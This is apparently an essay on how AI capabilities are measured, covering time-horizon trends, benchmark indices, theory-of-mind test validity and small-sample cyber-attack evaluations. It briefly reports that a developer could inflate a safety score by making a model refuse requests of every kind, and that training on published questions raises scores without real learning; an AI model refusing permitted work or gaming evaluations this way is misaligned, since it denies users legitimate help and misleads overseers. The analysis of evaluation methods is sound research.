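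Companies' records of their own work offer a partial check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed real research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites such data as evidence that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and says the gap is growing.

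If we fit METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two points for each month, the 50% horizon is roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. These horizons are far below METR's figures for leading models, as Naam argues, but they imply a doubling time of about five months, not much longer than the roughly four months in recent readings of METR's trend. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and Naam's case for a growing gap is based on the 80% success level, where he finds much slower growth from June to October. On this evidence, his objection to the length of the horizons is stronger than his objection to the trend.

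METR replaced its tasks again in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment than on coding.

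### How Epoch joins benchmarks that no model spans

A single benchmark can show only a few years of progress, because early language models score near zero on today's hard benchmarks and current models score near 100% on old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. The method treats each benchmark as a single task with a difficulty and a slope, and uses the AI model's percentage score in place of the chance of passing that an item response model would use.

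The following invented results show how two models that never took the same test can end up on one scale:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested |
| Middle | 95% | 27% |
| New | not tested | 88% |

If both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, the old model's score of 50% on that benchmark gives it an ability of 0. The middle model scored 95% on the easy benchmark, which is σ(3), so its ability is 3. It scored 27% on the hard benchmark, which is σ(−1), so that benchmark has a difficulty of 4. The new model scored 88% on the hard benchmark, which is σ(2), so its ability is 6.

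The new model's position depends entirely on the middle model's results. If the middle model had scored 98% on the easy benchmark, its ability would have been 3.9, and the hard benchmark and the new model would also have moved up by 0.9. In the real index, many models connect each pair of benchmarks, so one odd score matters less, but scores near 0% or 100% still connect benchmarks poorly.

Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also estimated that the computing power needed to train a model of the same ability fell about sixfold each year. In simulated data, their method could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months.

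Epoch's public index uses larger numbers. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch has estimated that the best score has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. At that rate, Astra's lead over Fable is less than two months of progress.

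The faster growth since 2024 has two possible explanations. Developers began releasing models that reason at length before they answer, and these may be improving faster. But researchers also published many new mathematics and programming benchmarks at about the same time, which test what those models do best. If the newer benchmarks give more weight to reasoning, the index would rise faster even if other abilities kept improving at the old rate. METR's trend steepened at around the same time, but it is not fully independent evidence, because METR's suite also goes from single steps to long programming problems as models get better.

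### One ability or several

Epoch's index assumes that one number is enough to describe a model. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption with results for more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The leaderboard's six benchmarks cover following instructions, mathematics, knowledge and several kinds of reasoning.

They compared six possible structures. One had a single ability behind all the questions, and another had six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark. They preferred a mixture, called a bifactor model, in which each question depends on a general ability g and on an ability s that is specific to its benchmark:

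P(pass) = σ(a₀g + a₁s − b).

Hardy and colleagues compared the structures by testing how well each distinguished passes from fails among outcomes not used to fit it. Given one random pass and one random fail, the single-ability model assigned the pass the higher probability 90% of the time, and the mixture did so 95% of the time. A single ability score therefore provides most of the mixture's predictive accuracy.

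The general ability, g, also increased most reliably with size. It was about one unit higher in models with ten times as many parameters. Only one specific ability, on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, benefited much from size beyond its effect on g. Models trained to follow instructions had a much higher specific ability on the instruction-following test, and seemed to have a lower one on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories.

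These differences matter most at the top of a ranking. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by g instead of by the leaderboard's average, about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of those in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. They attribute this to noise in the leaderboard. Some of the change in ranking probably occurs because the two scores are defined differently, since tuning a model for one benchmark raises its average but raises its g only a little.

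Even the best structure could not fully explain how strongly some questions were related. Some of the more flexible structures also fitted well when Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so the benchmarks' names are only a rough guide to which questions belong together. Many of the 4,000 entries are modified copies of a few base models, so the full set is much less informative than 4,000 independent entries would be.

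A single score describes safety poorly. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, one factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities on the eight benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. The three factors were strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that look suspicious, with correlations of about −0.7. A developer could raise a model's scores on the first two tests by making it refuse more requests of every kind, and this might appear as an improvement in a single safety score.

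Among leading models, the ranking depends on the subject. Jaeho Lee reports a record 170 for GPT-6 Astra on an index made only from mathematics benchmarks. On the software index it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 with 167. The success rates of OpenAI's agents varied far more between kinds of research work. The agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. An average of these rates would be useful mainly to people whose work combines the three kinds of task in the proportions the average uses.

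Scores for separate abilities also depend on assumptions about which abilities each task requires. Jo and Wilson fitted two models of skills to the same outcomes, including poor results on a film-recommendation task. In the first, weak social reasoning was the only possible explanation for those failures. The second also allowed for a lack of world knowledge, so its estimates of the AI systems' social reasoning were markedly higher.

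### Whether ability has a unit

Even if one number were enough to rank models, the distances between the numbers might mean nothing. In the item response formula, let A = e^θ and B = e^b. Then

σ(a(θ − b)) = A^a/(A^a + B^a).

Rewriting the formula in terms of A = e^θ, and using A instead of θ as a model's ability, leaves every predicted chance of passing the same. But three models released a year apart, with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 on the old scale, have abilities of 1, 2.7 and 7.4 on the new one. Progress is steady on the old scale and accelerates on the new one, and no task result could show which is right. Item response scales typically have this problem, because the evaluator's choice of formula determines the distances between abilities.

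METR's results can look just as different depending on whether they are measured in hours or doublings. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about seven hours longer than Opus 4.5's, an increase larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. Measured in doublings, the increase was 1.3. GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes by Timothy Lee's figures, so the progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 was 6.2 doublings, about five times as much. Hardly anyone would say that a minor new version was a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI, which suggests that ability does not grow in proportion to hours.

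Hours are a good unit for task length. Unlike points on an index, they have a true zero and a meaning outside the test. Employers pay by the hour, and a firm can check whether an agent completes two-hour jobs. Defenders of the time horizon can cite these advantages, but they don't make hours a unit of ability, because the time a task takes depends on who does it.

The case for odds as the unit depends on all tasks having the same discrimination. One more unit of ability would then multiply the odds of passing by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of the eight benchmarks they studied, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all of them. Even with equal discrimination, the unit would describe success on test questions, and nobody knows how that translates into skill at mathematics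 or programming generally.

Many uses don't need equal units. Stretching the scale, even unevenly, doesn't change a ranking or a prediction that a model will pass 80% of a known set of tasks. Forecasts do depend on the scale, because extending a straight line in points gives a different result from extending one in e^points. But forecasters can compare scales by their results. A trend that has been straight for years on one scale is a reason to use that scale for the next forecast, whether or not its units are natural.

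Claims that progress has sped up are harder to defend. A METR assessment published in November 2026 found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR's summary that Anthropic had made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year". The interval was calculated with the index's units treated as fixed, so it excludes any error from the choice of scale.

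The choice of scale matters less when the change is sudden. If the rate of progress doubled overnight, any smooth stretching of the scale would affect the days just before and just after almost equally, so the rate would still double. But a gradual increase over two years could disappear completely on another scale. A sharp bend in October 2025 would therefore be better evidence of a real acceleration than a gentle curve with the same overall ratio, provided that nobody added new benchmarks at that point. METR had other evidence too, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strongly that evidence supports the figure.

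### What existing records cannot show

A scale fitted to past results does not measure abilities that no benchmark covers. A model's general ability can be used to guess roughly at them, since models that do well on known tests often do well on new ones. But that pattern comes from models that developers trained in similar ways on similar data. It might not hold for a model trained very differently, and no one can tell from the records until someone tests such a model.

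Tasks that every model fails provide little information about the models' abilities. In one of METR's new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. If a system fails every task in a set, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its ability θ is minus infinity, because lowering θ always makes the failures more probable. In practice, evaluators can only set an upper limit on the system's ability.

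Public records also lag behind the companies' own models. According to the Indian Express, the productivity gains that METR found at Anthropic came from unreleased internal models, three of which the company had finished training between July and October 2026. An index of public models would have shown their abilities only after their release.

Existing records are still useful for judging a new ability once someone has written tasks for it. Suppose Tarn's developers say it can now detect fraud, which no benchmark covers. They could write a hundred workbooks with disguised fraud and give them to Tarn and thirty other systems whose abilities they know from other tests. If the thirty systems' pass rates rise smoothly with general ability and Tarn's pass rate lies on the same curve, its general ability explains its result. If the curve predicts 20% for Tarn and it detects 70%, general ability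 doesn't explain the difference. The developers would then have to find out whether the difference comes from skill at detecting fraud or familiarity with the way they disguised it.

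## Studies of whether a score measures the ability it names

Tarn's result on the fraud workbooks could reflect skill or familiarity, and more outcomes from the same test can't show which. This is a question of validity, the degree to which evidence supports the meaning given to a score.

Suppose the script that plants faults in Tarn's workbooks also changes the font of every cell it touches. A rival program looks for the odd font and copies the formula from the cell above. It repairs 970 of 1,000 workbooks, with a 95% interval of 96% to 98%, and its makers advertise it as 97% accurate at repairing accounting errors. Despite the precise score, that claim is false, because an accountant who mistypes a formula doesn't change the font, so the program misses nearly every fault in real workbooks.

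Psychologists have long faced this problem, because they test things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the kinds of evidence psychologists collect. A score has content validity if the tasks cover all the important parts of an ability. It has predictive validity if it predicts later performance, which the font-spotting program's score does not. A score should also correlate with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) but not with tests of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity).

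### Theory of mind, from a few stories to forty tasks

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, want and believe. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about false beliefs. In one type, called unexpected transfer, Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. A child who keeps track of Sally's beliefs will say she'll look for it on the table. In the other type, called unexpected contents, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the child has to say what that person thinks is inside.

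In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed GPT-4 passing a few scenarios of this kind and concluded that it had "a very advanced theory of mind" (quoted in Hu, Sosa and Ullman, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, 2025). The demonstration did not rule out that GPT-4 had used a shortcut.

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) scored several models on 40 false-belief tasks. The GPT-3 model davinci-001 solved about 40% of them. Its successor, davinci-002, solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds, and the next version, davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, solved 90%.

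Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two of the stories that GPT-3.5 had passed and changed a detail or two in each. In the first story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. Each change should have led the model to a different answer, but it mostly kept to the old one:

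| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The basket and box are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers instead of in them, and John looks around | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
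| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

These figures come from asking what the character believes. The model sometimes did better when Ullman asked indirectly. When the prompt described Sam as delighted with her transparent bag, the model gave popcorn a higher probability than chocolate as the completion of "She loves eating". Ullman had first reported a failure on this prompt too, but later found that an accidental double space had made chocolate the more likely completion.

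### What a few failures can show

Ullman argues that an average should not hide such failures. If a machine correctly answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 but fails completely on 213 × 261, its success rate is above 99%, but the machine has probably memorized answers instead of learning to multiply.

In a revised version of his study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) replied that a few chosen failures show nothing about how often a model fails. He added that a model can fail, as it can succeed, for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. A child who does not know the word "regatta" may miss a question on an intelligence test that uses it, and GPT-3.5 may have failed the transparent-bag task because it did not understand transparency.

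Both have a point, because they are discussing different claims. Ullman picked his examples and says that he tried others, so they can't show how often GPT-3.5 fails, just as hand-picked successes couldn't show how often it succeeds. But his examples count against the claim that GPT-3.5 had a general ability to track beliefs, because anyone with that ability would find the altered stories easy.

Later work partly supports Kosinski's explanation. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-bag story step by step to find out why models failed on it. Their results suggest that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it, which is a gap in common sense but not necessarily in theory of mind. This gap can't explain the error about Mark, because he moved the cat himself and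 the containers in that story were opaque.

### Sixteen right answers or none

Kosinski's revised study has a much stricter design. To reduce the risk that models had seen the stories in training, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote new ones, which Kosinski later revised on reviewers' advice. He also gave each task three control stories in which the character's belief is true. In the controls for the popcorn bag task, Sam looks inside, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. Kosinski then reversed all four stories by swapping the popcorn and the chocolate. Each of the eight stories came with one question about the facts and one about the character's belief. A model solved the task only if it answered all 16 questions correctly.

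The scores fell sharply for the older models:

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks with controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-davinci-002 | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 75% |

Revising the stories lowered davinci-003's score to 60%, and adding the controls lowered it further to 20%, so Ullman's doubts about that model were justified. GPT-4 kept most of its score, which is much better evidence of an ability than its 95% on the original tasks.

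An average over the questions would have hidden this difference. For example, a program could always answer the factual question correctly and answer the belief question by repeating the label. It would pass the false-belief story and the story with the correct label, but it would be wrong about Sam's belief when she has looked inside or heard from her cousin. It would therefore answer 12 of the 16 questions correctly, or 75%, without representing anyone's beliefs. It would score zero under Kosinski's rule, but 100% if each task consisted only of the false-belief story and its reversal.

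Under the strict rule, a model can also fail a task because of an occasional slip. If errors are independent, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly gets all 16 right in 0.9¹⁶, or 19%, of the tasks, and one that answers 98% correctly does so in 72%. These results are close to those of davinci-003 and GPT-4, so the large gap between them could reflect a fairly small difference in accuracy on single questions. In practice, errors probably cluster in certain stories, which would mean that the two models' average accuracy was below 90% and 98%. Readers can't tell from the number of solved tasks whether GPT-4 made scattered slips or consistently misunderstood a quarter of the tasks. They need the results for each question, and Kosinski published his data and code.

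GPT-4's score of 75% is also less certain than Kosinski's 95% interval of 66% to 84% implies. That interval is about what 80 independent outcomes would give, but there were only 40 tasks, for which the Wilson interval is 60% to 86%. The score also depends on the equal mix of two task types, because GPT-4 scored 90% on unexpected contents and 60% on unexpected transfer.

Kosinski found that 11 models' scores on two types of false-belief task correlated at 0.98, and suggests that a single factor, such as an ability to detect false beliefs, drives both. The correlation shows that the scores are reliable, but it is weak evidence about what they measure. The models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and many solved none of the tasks. Almost any two language tests would correlate strongly across such a group, because the later models are better at nearly everything. To show discriminant validity, Kosinski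 would need to test the models on equally long and complicated stories with no beliefs to track, and the false-belief scores would have to differ systematically from the scores on those stories.

Scoring is usually less strict in studies of children, so in that respect the comparison with six-year-olds put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. But a test can be valid for children and not for a language model. Ullman notes that children receive far less input than a language model, and that there is reason to think they are built differently. Hu and colleagues give the mirror test as an example. An animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror and passes by touching the dot. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognizing itself, but the test would still be reasonable for children.

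Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. Some researchers mean that a model gives the same answers as people, and others mean that it reaches them by the same kind of computation. The positive results mostly concern answers, while the altered stories are meant to reveal something about the computation. A firm that wants a polite customer assistant may care only about the answers, as long as they stay correct in situations the test did not include. The computation matters to the firm mainly because it affects whether they do.

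### Newer models and harder tests

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most research on theory of mind in these models had used false-belief tests. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025), GPT-4 and the reasoning model R1 had perfect scores on stories with the same five events as the Sally-Anne test, a well-known false-belief test, but did far worse on randomly generated stories of the same length. Twelve students averaged 96% on the generated stories, so these were not unreasonably hard. A perfect score on the Sally-Anne plot therefore poorly predicted how well the models tracked beliefs in other plots.

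In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new alterations based on Ullman's principles, because newer models may have seen the published ones in training. Models that reason at length before answering coped better than others with changes to the stories and the prompts. De Haan and colleagues think that these models find the right solution more reliably, and doubt that they reason about minds in a fundamentally new way. Milletarì and Kundu found something similar with office tasks, where training mostly made a model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

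In the most demanding of these tests, models must change beliefs instead of answering questions about them. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked six models to bring about certain beliefs among people in a simulated building. The models could move people and objects but could not persuade anyone by talking. For example, to make Liam falsely believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, a model can let him see it there, send him out and then move the machine. Some goals involve beliefs about beliefs, and some tasks combine two or three goals. A model passed only if every part of the goal was true at the end. The 600 tasks consisted of 120 goals, each in five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception.

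GPT-5 passed about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the 40 human participants, who may have been better than average because they had first passed two easy tasks. GPT-5's results varied more from one setting to another than the participants' results did. This raises doubts about the score's validity, since a change from a hospital to a hotel should make no difference to someone keeping track of who has seen what. Both people and models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones.

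Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions about what the characters believed, and again required every answer to be correct. This makes it possible to check whether success at answering questions predicts success at acting. On false-belief tasks, it was a poor predictor for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose odds of passing the action version were about an eighth of its odds of passing the question version. At that ratio, an 80% chance of passing the question version corresponds to a 34% chance of passing the action version. For GPT-5, the difference was too small to confirm. The same question-and-answer score can therefore support a claim about how one model acts but not about how another does.

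Skill at one part of theory of mind doesn't guarantee skill at the others. In one set of results from *OmniToM* (2026), which covers seven types of test, the small model Mistral-Small scored 86 on false-belief stories but 44 on its worst type. GPT-5's scores ranged from 73 to 91. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) tested longer chains of mental states, such as what one person thinks another believes a third person knows. GPT-4 reached the adult level overall and exceeded it on chains of six.

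These results make it hard to argue that language models succeed only on familiar stories, but they don't show how the models succeed. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend the approach used by animal researchers, who rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, one at a time and combine several kinds of evidence. But each harder test also requires other skills. The building task requires planning, so a model that fails it may still understand beliefs. Hu and colleagues similarly object that deliberately tricky stories may measure general reasoning more than theory of mind.

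### What the makers of benchmarks report

Few benchmarks get as much scrutiny as Kosinski's forty tasks. Bean and colleagues reviewed how researchers justify their benchmarks. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. They searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. After comparing an AI model's labels with human labels for 50 papers, they used the model to screen for relevance, which left 522. Then 29 experts read those papers and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

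Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure. Nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness", so only about two in five papers had a definition that most researchers would accept. A contested definition can still be useful if it is clear, because readers can decide whether it matches the ability they care about. When a paper gives no definition, readers have to guess from the benchmark's name.

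Only 16.0% of the papers reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the others, readers can't tell from the reported comparison whether a two-point lead is more than luck. Of all the papers, 53.4% presented some evidence of validity, 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, and fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks.

The way researchers choose questions can also limit what a score means. In 27.0% of papers, researchers relied at least partly on easily available data. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses an exam designed for pupils without calculators. The exam will use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

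The review's percentages are approximate because the categories require judgement. When two experts independently coded 46 of the papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published outside these conferences, and anything published after 2024.

### Uneven skills behind one total

A model may be better at some parts of an ability than at others, even if the ability is well defined. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the papers described what they measured as a combination of several abilities, and recommend measuring the parts separately. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) studied how well a total score represents such parts, testing 36 models from five families (Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-3 and OLMo 2) on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks.

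Benchmarks rarely come with a list of their parts, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues let the models' behaviour determine the groups. They put questions together when a model's predictions for them were similar. They then calculated a number from 0 to 1 called Harmony, which is high when a model's performance is spread evenly over the groups. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the model's score on each group and its average μ over the whole benchmark.
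2. Give each group a weight equal to its share of the questions times exp(−((score − μ)/b)²), so a group far from the average gets little weight. The constant b depends on how far the group scores typically lie from their median.
3. Rescale the weights to add up to 1 and calculate their entropy, a measure that is largest when all the weights are equal.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed very similar questions from benchmarks, so that no one kind would dominate, and checked how much the scores changed. Scores stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with high Harmony, but often changed significantly on PubMedQA, which is about medical research. Part of this difference comes from the method, which removed more questions from benchmarks with low Harmony. But the result is still a reason for caution about a total score on PubMedQA, because the total depends on how many questions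 of each kind happened to be included.

Harmony is not a measure of how large the differences between groups are. The following invented models took a biology test with four equally large parts:

| Model | Microbes | Animals | Plants | Genetics | Average | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 68% | 62% | 60% | 65% | 0.98 |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 35% | 65% | 0.79 |
| C | 95% | 95% | 35% | 35% | 65% | 1.00 |

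Model B's low value correctly reflects one weak subject. Model C has the most uneven skills of the three, yet it gets the highest possible value. This happens because all its parts lie 30 points from the average and b grows with the typical distance, so the formula gives the parts equal weight. Uzunoğlu and colleagues state that Harmony describes the pattern of performance, whereas variance describes the size of the differences. A botanist choosing between these models needs their scores on plants.

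### Publishing every result

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (2023), Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues argued that researchers should break down their results by task features and publish the outcome for each item. Readers can combine these outcomes in many ways, but can't recover them from a total. With Tarn's item-level results, a bank could calculate the pass rate on loan workbooks alone, another developer could run a paired comparison, and a sceptic could check whether the successes all involve cells in an odd font. None of them would have to repeat the test or anticipate the others' questions.

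Total scores are still useful. A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs a way to get from a thousand outcomes to one decision. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also want a single number reported alongside the breakdown, because readers can't easily compare dozens of sub-scores across models and benchmarks.

Sub-scores are also much noisier than totals. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of passing each of 1,000 questions, and an evaluator sorts them into 20 subjects of 50. The standard error of a subject's score is 7 points, against 1.6 for the total. Although the system is equally good at every subject, its best and worst scores will typically differ by about 26 points. Someone who reads only the breakdown will see strengths and weaknesses that don't exist. Evaluators can guard against this by choosing the subjects before they see the results, reporting a confidence interval for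 each score, and testing apparent weaknesses on new questions.

Developers could also train models on published questions, which would raise scores without showing what the models had learned. Ullman declined to provide a systematic set of altered stories for this reason. An evaluator can mostly avoid this problem by releasing each outcome with an identifier and a description ("loan workbook, circular reference, failed") while keeping the workbook private. Outsiders could then check the arithmetic and look for patterns, but they would have to trust the descriptions.

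### How much reasoning instead of whether

Scores broken down by subject still depend on how hard each subject's questions are. A model might pass 80% of one reasoning test and 20% of another, and neither figure shows whether it can reason. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues examined how much reasoning a task demands and how much a model can handle.

The researchers wrote 18 scales for the demands a question can make, including several kinds of reasoning and knowledge. Each scale has levels from 0 to 5 and above, with written descriptions and examples. A language model rates every question using these descriptions and examples. One tax workbook might need little reasoning but a lot of specialist knowledge, and another the reverse. The researchers then compare the ratings with the passes and fails of the model being tested, to estimate the level on each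 scale at which it succeeds about half the time. These levels form a profile of the tested model.

METR and Epoch AI judge a task's difficulty mostly from attempts by people or AI models. Ratings on the demand scales depend only on a question's content, so an evaluator can rate a new question before any person or AI model has tried it.

Rating how much knowledge and reasoning each question requires also tests what existing benchmarks measure. If most questions in a "reasoning" benchmark are rated high for knowledge, a model can fail it for lack of facts, so the name is misleading. If all the questions need about the same amount of reasoning, the benchmark can't show where a model's limit lies.

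Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 63 tasks and 15 language models, and used the ratings to predict whether a model would pass a given question. Their predictions were better than those of two methods that use the question text directly, especially on tasks and benchmarks the predictor had not seen. This is evidence of predictive validity, which a benchmark's total score rarely offers. If Tarn reliably handles reasoning up to level 3, its developers have some reason to expect it to struggle with a level 5 audit, even if they have never tested it on one.

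But the ratings would not have exposed the font-spotting program, because a rater who reads the workbooks would record how much accounting they seem to need, and the program passes them without doing any. Accurate predictions on new workbooks from the same script would make the wrong interpretation more convincing.

### Separating ability from size

Another way to examine validity is to fit a statistical model that separates abilities from factors correlated with them. The most important of these factors is the size of the language model, because larger models do better on almost every benchmark. Similarly, among pupils aged 5 to 15, older children do better at both reading and arithmetic, so a statistician who ignored age might extract one "general ability" from all the tests that mostly measured age.

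*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a University of Oxford thesis, argues that two methods used in earlier analyses of language models can mismeasure ability. Latent factor models, which psychologists developed for people, leave out the size of the language models, and the main ability they find is largely a proxy for size. Observational scaling laws, a method from computer science, reduce many benchmark scores to a few numbers and use these to predict other scores. They don't account for error in the benchmarks, so flaws in the tests can distort the estimates of ability.

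Kearns combines scaling laws and the latent factor model in his structured capabilities model. In it, an AI model's size influences several unobserved abilities, which in turn influence its benchmark scores, and each score can contain error. He fitted all three approaches to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. His model fitted better than the latent factor model on measures that penalize unnecessary complexity and, unlike that model, did not produce one dominant factor that tracked size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling laws did.

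The second result is better evidence of validity, because a flexible model can fit old scores well even if its factors don't match any real abilities. But the benchmarks that Kearns left out came from the same leaderboard, so the result provides little evidence about how these abilities relate to practical work. Someone also has to decide what to call each ability. A factor that links three mathematics benchmarks could be mathematical reasoning, familiarity with exam questions, or skill at writing answers in the expected format.

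Kearns suggests that many flawed mathematics benchmarks could together give a good estimate of mathematical ability, by the law of large numbers. This works for independent flaws, such as an occasional wrong answer key, but not for contamination that affects all the benchmarks. To check for contamination, an evaluator could write new problems of the same difficulty and see whether a model's score drops more on them than the scores of models that never saw the original problems.

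## Evaluations with very few successes

Analyses of public leaderboards can draw on thousands of outcomes for each model. Tests of whether an AI system can attack a company's network, or help a beginner do advanced laboratory work, often yield about ten outcomes, most or all of them failures. Yet developers and governments use these tests to decide whether a model is safe to release.

The counts are small because the tasks are long and expensive, and systems rarely complete them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates a person would need 20 hours to finish it. A model may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the newest models got ten attempts each. On a harder AISI test from late 2026, GPT-6 Astra needed a median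 of 42.6 hours and $429 per success, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

### What no passes in ten attempts rules out

If a system passes a task with probability p, it fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten attempts it is 26%. A system that passes more than 26% of the time would probably have passed at least once, but any lower rate remains plausible. (This bound puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. The two-sided Wilson interval reaches 28%.)

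| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible pass rate | Chance that a system with a 5% pass rate fails them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 77% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 21% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | under 0.1% |

For n attempts, the bound is close to 3/n when n is at least 30. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 failed attempts. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost per attempt, that would cost nearly $130,000 for one task and one model.

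Before Mythos Preview, no model had completed AISI's 32-step attack. AISI had given Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten attempts each at the full budget, and Claude Opus 4.5 five. Zero successes in ten attempts is compatible with a completion rate of up to 26%, and zero in five with a rate of up to 45%. Even a much lower rate can matter to someone who can keep trying. With a 5% chance per attempt, 50 independent attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success.

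The bound also applies only to the harness and budget used in the test. AISI found that models kept making progress as their budgets grew, up to the limit of 100 million tokens. The Decoder notes that in AISI's later results, GPT-4o's progress flattened early, while the newest models' progress rose steeply after the first million tokens. Ten failures on a small budget are therefore weak evidence about what a recent model would do with a large one.

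### Three completions, then six

The completion rate on the 32-step attack appears to have doubled between two versions of Mythos Preview. The first version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce such a difference. Suppose the two versions are equally good, and write the 20 results on cards, nine marked "completed" and eleven marked "failed". After shuffling, deal ten cards to each version. The chance that the first version gets exactly three of the nine completions is

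C(10,3) × C(10,6) / C(20,9) = 25,200 / 167,960 = 15%,

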